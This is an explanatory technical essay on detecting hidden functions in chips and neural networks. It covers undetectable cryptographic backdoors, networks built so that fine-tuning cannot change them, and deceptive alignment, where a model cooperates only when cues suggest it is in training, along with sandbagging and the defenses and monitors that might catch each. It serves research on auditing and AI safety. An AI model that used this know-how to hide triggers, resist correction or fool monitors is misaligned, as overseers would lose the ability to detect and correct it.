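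Memory makes the problem harder because the output then also depends on earlier inputs. Checkers usually match the registers in one design with those in the other and compare only the logic between registers, which splits one large problem into many small ones. This doesn't work if the two designs store different things in their registers. Some circuits without memory are also hard to check, and large multipliers are the standard example. No known method is fast for every circuit.

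Property checking needs only one design. An engineer writes a rule, such as "a program's privilege level rises only when the processor executes one of these instructions", and a solver looks for a sequence of inputs that breaks it. The solver often searches only a limited number of clock cycles, so a search of 100 cycles would miss a trojan that counts to 1,000 before acting. To cover any length of time, the engineer has to prove that the rule holds at the start, and that whenever it holds in one cycle it also holds in the next.

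The proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, so a processor can satisfy the privilege rule and still leak an encryption key. Both kinds of proof apply to a design file, so they can't rule out a change that the foundry made afterwards. To detect such a change, engineers still have to compare the chip with a golden layout.

### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

A trained network is a mathematical function with known weights, so people can prove things about it too. The usual property is local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given one gets the same label. The simplest way to prove it is to work out the range of values that each neuron can take. Consider a network with two neurons:

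h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

o = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so o lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If a positive output means "approve", this short calculation proves that the network approves all of the infinitely many inputs in this region.

The true range of o is narrower, from 0.3 to 0.7, because x₂ cancels when the network adds h₁ and h₂. The method misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent. This imprecision grows over many layers, until the calculated range includes both positive and negative values and is useless for a proof. Exact methods split each neuron into two cases, at zero or above it. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although a good solver can exclude most of them in groups.

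Childress and colleagues consider formal verification promising against backdoors in a network's structure, but note that the network's size and complexity limit its use. They add that the compiled network may differ from the source definition that the verifier examined.

Even a much faster verifier would need a property to prove. Proving local robustness around ordinary inputs doesn't rule out a trigger that looks nothing like them. To prove that a model M has no undeclared capability, the verifier would have to show that C(M, E\*) − D is empty, meaning that M fails at every task outside D under every condition in E\*. Nobody has a formula for "every task outside D". Even for one named task, such as writing working malware, the verifier would need a formula that decides whether a text is working malware. If E\* includes fine-tuning, the proof would also have to cover every model that fine-tuning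 could produce. Chip engineers avoid these problems because a complete specification gives the right output for every input, so a proof of equivalence rules out hidden functions without naming them.

Rules about an agent's actions are easier to verify. If an agent must never send a payment without approval, engineers can enforce the rule in the software that carries out the agent's requests, and verify that software like any other program. The proof then shows that the agent cannot send an unapproved payment through that software, whatever the model is capable of.

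### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application, change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount, and reverse the decision. If h̃ is the backdoored model, with outputs −1 and 1, the key turns any input x into a nearby input x′ such that

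h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The table gives the three main results.

| What the auditor has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
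| Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and training data | Random Fourier features: one hidden layer of cosine neurons with random weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, x), with random weights | The planted clique problem, about finding a hidden group in a random network, is hard |

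A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can use any such function to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which this model differs from the original, and seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help them find new ones.

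This holds even for an auditor who can read the weights, although that auditor might notice the machinery for checking signatures, which the construction is not designed to hide. A chip trojan could use the same kind of trigger. Rare-node testing and equivalence checking could not be expected to find an input that activates it, but the extra circuitry would be far larger than an ordinary trigger.

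In the two full-access results, the backdoor is hidden even from someone who reads everything. The first layer's weights in these models are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the last layer. The dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For the cosine networks, it draws them from a distribution that has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Telling these numbers from genuinely random ones is the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. Anyone who sees one input before and after the company altered it can obtain this backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other, a weakness the signature version lacks.

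Goldwasser and colleagues describe the full-access results as a proof of concept. They leave open whether the backdoor would survive training that changes all the weights, as training does in most networks.

Further training can be provably useless against a network built to resist it. Any network can be rebuilt at about the same size, with one more layer, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every training objective, which means gradient descent changes nothing. This would defeat the fine-tuning tests used on sandbagging models, but an auditor who found that training never changed the weights would have good reason to reject the model.

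The results also limit what a robustness verifier can achieve. Suppose an honest training method always produces perfectly robust models. A backdoored copy can look exactly like one of them even though a tiny change to any input would flip its answer. An efficient verifier that never certifies a vulnerable model must refuse to certify nearly all the robust ones too, because certifying them would distinguish them from the backdoored copies.

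One remedy is for the company to prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm with random numbers supplied by the customer or generated jointly by several independent servers. This method suits a customer who knows how to train the model and lacks only the computing power. It is much harder to apply if the customer is also paying for the company's expertise.

### Whether the 2026 lattice results matter

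A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A typical hard problem is to find a point very close to the origin. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity that makes cryptography more efficient. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that two widely used structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

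The attack is far from practical. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the attack has an advantage only when a size parameter called the degree is extremely large, while current standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two of those standards.

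The CLWE backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which need no special structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. The backdoor theorem therefore probably stands, but this is an inference. CIRG doesn't discuss CLWE, and the title of Anthropic's main paper mentions "integral lattices" as well as structured ones.

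A disputed result from August 2026 would matter more if it is correct. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) describes a method that would solve general lattice problems quickly on a quantum computer. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry answered with a theorem that appears to rule the method out. Simon responded in a revised version in October, and as of 11 October neither side had withdrawn its claim. If Simon is right, the main reason to believe that CLWE is hard disappears. The other two backdoors would be unaffected, because the signature backdoor can use any one-way function and the ReLU backdoor relies on the hardness of planted clique.

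### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. It concerns some class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from F.
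2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F that gives a different answer from f on x\*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one clean.

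With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about

1 − constant × VC(F) × ε

and never less than one half. VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. For rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t", it is 1. One input can get either answer, but with two inputs no such rule answers 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger.

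The defender's winning strategy is to train a new function on a limited sample of the suspect function's outputs, then check whether the two functions agree on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Suppose VC(F) is 10 and ε is one in 100,000. With about 20,000 examples per round, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including any input on which f and f\* differ. The new function's average error is at most 10/20,000, or 0.05%, and the defender loses the game no more than about 0.15% of the time.

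A rarer trigger helps the defender in this game, who only has to recognise it, but it helps the attacker in logic testing, where the tester has to find it. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of weights, so for a model with 8 billion weights the guarantee holds only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 8 billion.

The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for a class of functions whenever a fast algorithm can learn that class from examples. But they prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks can. The second proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two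 programs with the same behaviour it came from. An attacker can use it to hide a change to a circuit's output on a single input. Even a defender who has the whole circuit and the trigger can then do hardly better than guess whether the circuit was changed.

### Looking at how the answer came about

Decision trees are one natural class of functions for which the defence takes very little computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf *k* questions deep receives 1 in 2ᵏ of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input ends up at least 30 questions deep is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the clean tree or the altered one. A random trigger seldom reaches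 a deep leaf in the clean tree, so it usually reaches one in the altered tree, and the defender can flag any input that ends up unusually deep.

This resembles rare-node testing in chips, because it treats an unusual route through the computation as evidence of a trigger. Christiano and colleagues also give an example that defeats a simple version of the idea. With four inputs, the clean function is x₃ AND x₄, and the altered one is

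f\* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃

The two differ only when x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0. The same construction works for any number of inputs, so with 30 inputs the trigger is one pattern in about a billion. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives each of the four possible pairs of values at least an eighth of the time. Each wire leading into a gate therefore takes each of its two values at least a quarter of the time, so none of these wires would count as rare even under MERO's generous 20% threshold.

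Rewriting the altered formula as (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄) exposes the extra condition, and an equivalence checker given a copy of the clean function would detect the difference. Nobody has a comparable way to rewrite a neural network's computation so that a hidden condition becomes visible.

### A model that deceives without an attacker

Christiano and colleagues, working at the Alignment Research Center, were mainly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and stops when those cues are missing. In the game, f would be a fully cooperative model, f\* the deceptive one, and x\* an input on which f\* stops cooperating. Detecting x\* on arrival would be useful because the developer could have a monitor check each input.

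They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the game forces the attacker to use a random trigger and nothing makes a deceptive model's cues random. Training new functions on the suspect's answers may work in the game only because the samples miss the random trigger. It is also an unsatisfying defence when a similar learning process produced the deception. They are more hopeful about methods like the one for decision trees. A method that could identify the mechanism by which a model infers that it is in training should still work when nobody planted the behaviour.

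The negative result applies only loosely to trained networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but it may well produce a network too tangled for people to understand. However, a developer who suspects deception has the training data and a record of the whole process. In the circuit proof, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the circuit would find the trigger easily, and the training record might provide a similar advantage.

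Latent capabilities fit the game less well because there is usually no clean function f to start from, and the capability may appear on many inputs rather than very few.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods make a model safe without establishing whether it had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to soap, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

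The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add and subtract two-digit numbers, wrapping round at 100, but give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, such as 60, and has the program compute 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which wraps round to 65. The program then computes 77 + 65, which wraps round to 42. All three answers are right together at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result. An error planted at 17 + 25 rarely affects that result, because the program is hardly ever given that sum.

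The same approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for an input x\*, the defender picks two other inputs on a line through x\*, both on the same side of it. Each looks like an ordinary random input on its own. If they are 4 and 6 units from x\* and the model's answers are 14 and 16, the prediction for x\* is 10, whatever the model would answer there. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the predictions. This method needs no labelled examples, while learning the relationship from scratch would take roughly as many as there are input variables, or more. In the basic version, however, small errors in the model's answers grow in proportion to the number of variables.

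The 2022 paper proposed averaging the model's answers over inputs close to x\*. An attacker can defeat this by corrupting the answers to all of those inputs, which hardly affects the model's overall accuracy. The newer method uses inputs from the whole range, and the attacker can't corrupt the answers to most of those without noticeably reducing that accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check, and that the correct answers follow a simple function, one that is nearly linear, nearly polynomial, or in a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody can assume the latter about the right response to an arbitrary request to an AI agent. Taylor and colleagues relied on the same idea, but without a guarantee, when they recommended training away possible sandbagging without first proving that it was there.

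### Skilled attackers, clumsy ones and accidents

The impossibility theorems establish only that some backdoors are undetectable. Backdoors that researchers plant by ordinary fine-tuning are often easy to detect, as Microsoft's scanner results showed.

An undetectable backdoor also requires someone who holds a secret key. Nothing in ordinary training favors a function that only the key holder can activate, so a latent capability is more likely to respond to many different prompts or to a little fine-tuning. A model that sandbags without anyone having designed it to is harder to classify, because it has no cryptographic key but its behavior may depend on cues that testers can't imitate convincingly.

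A search that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence against accidents and careless attackers than against skilled attackers. A buyer who fears a skilled attacker may gain more from controlling the training, including its random numbers, than from searching the finished weights again.
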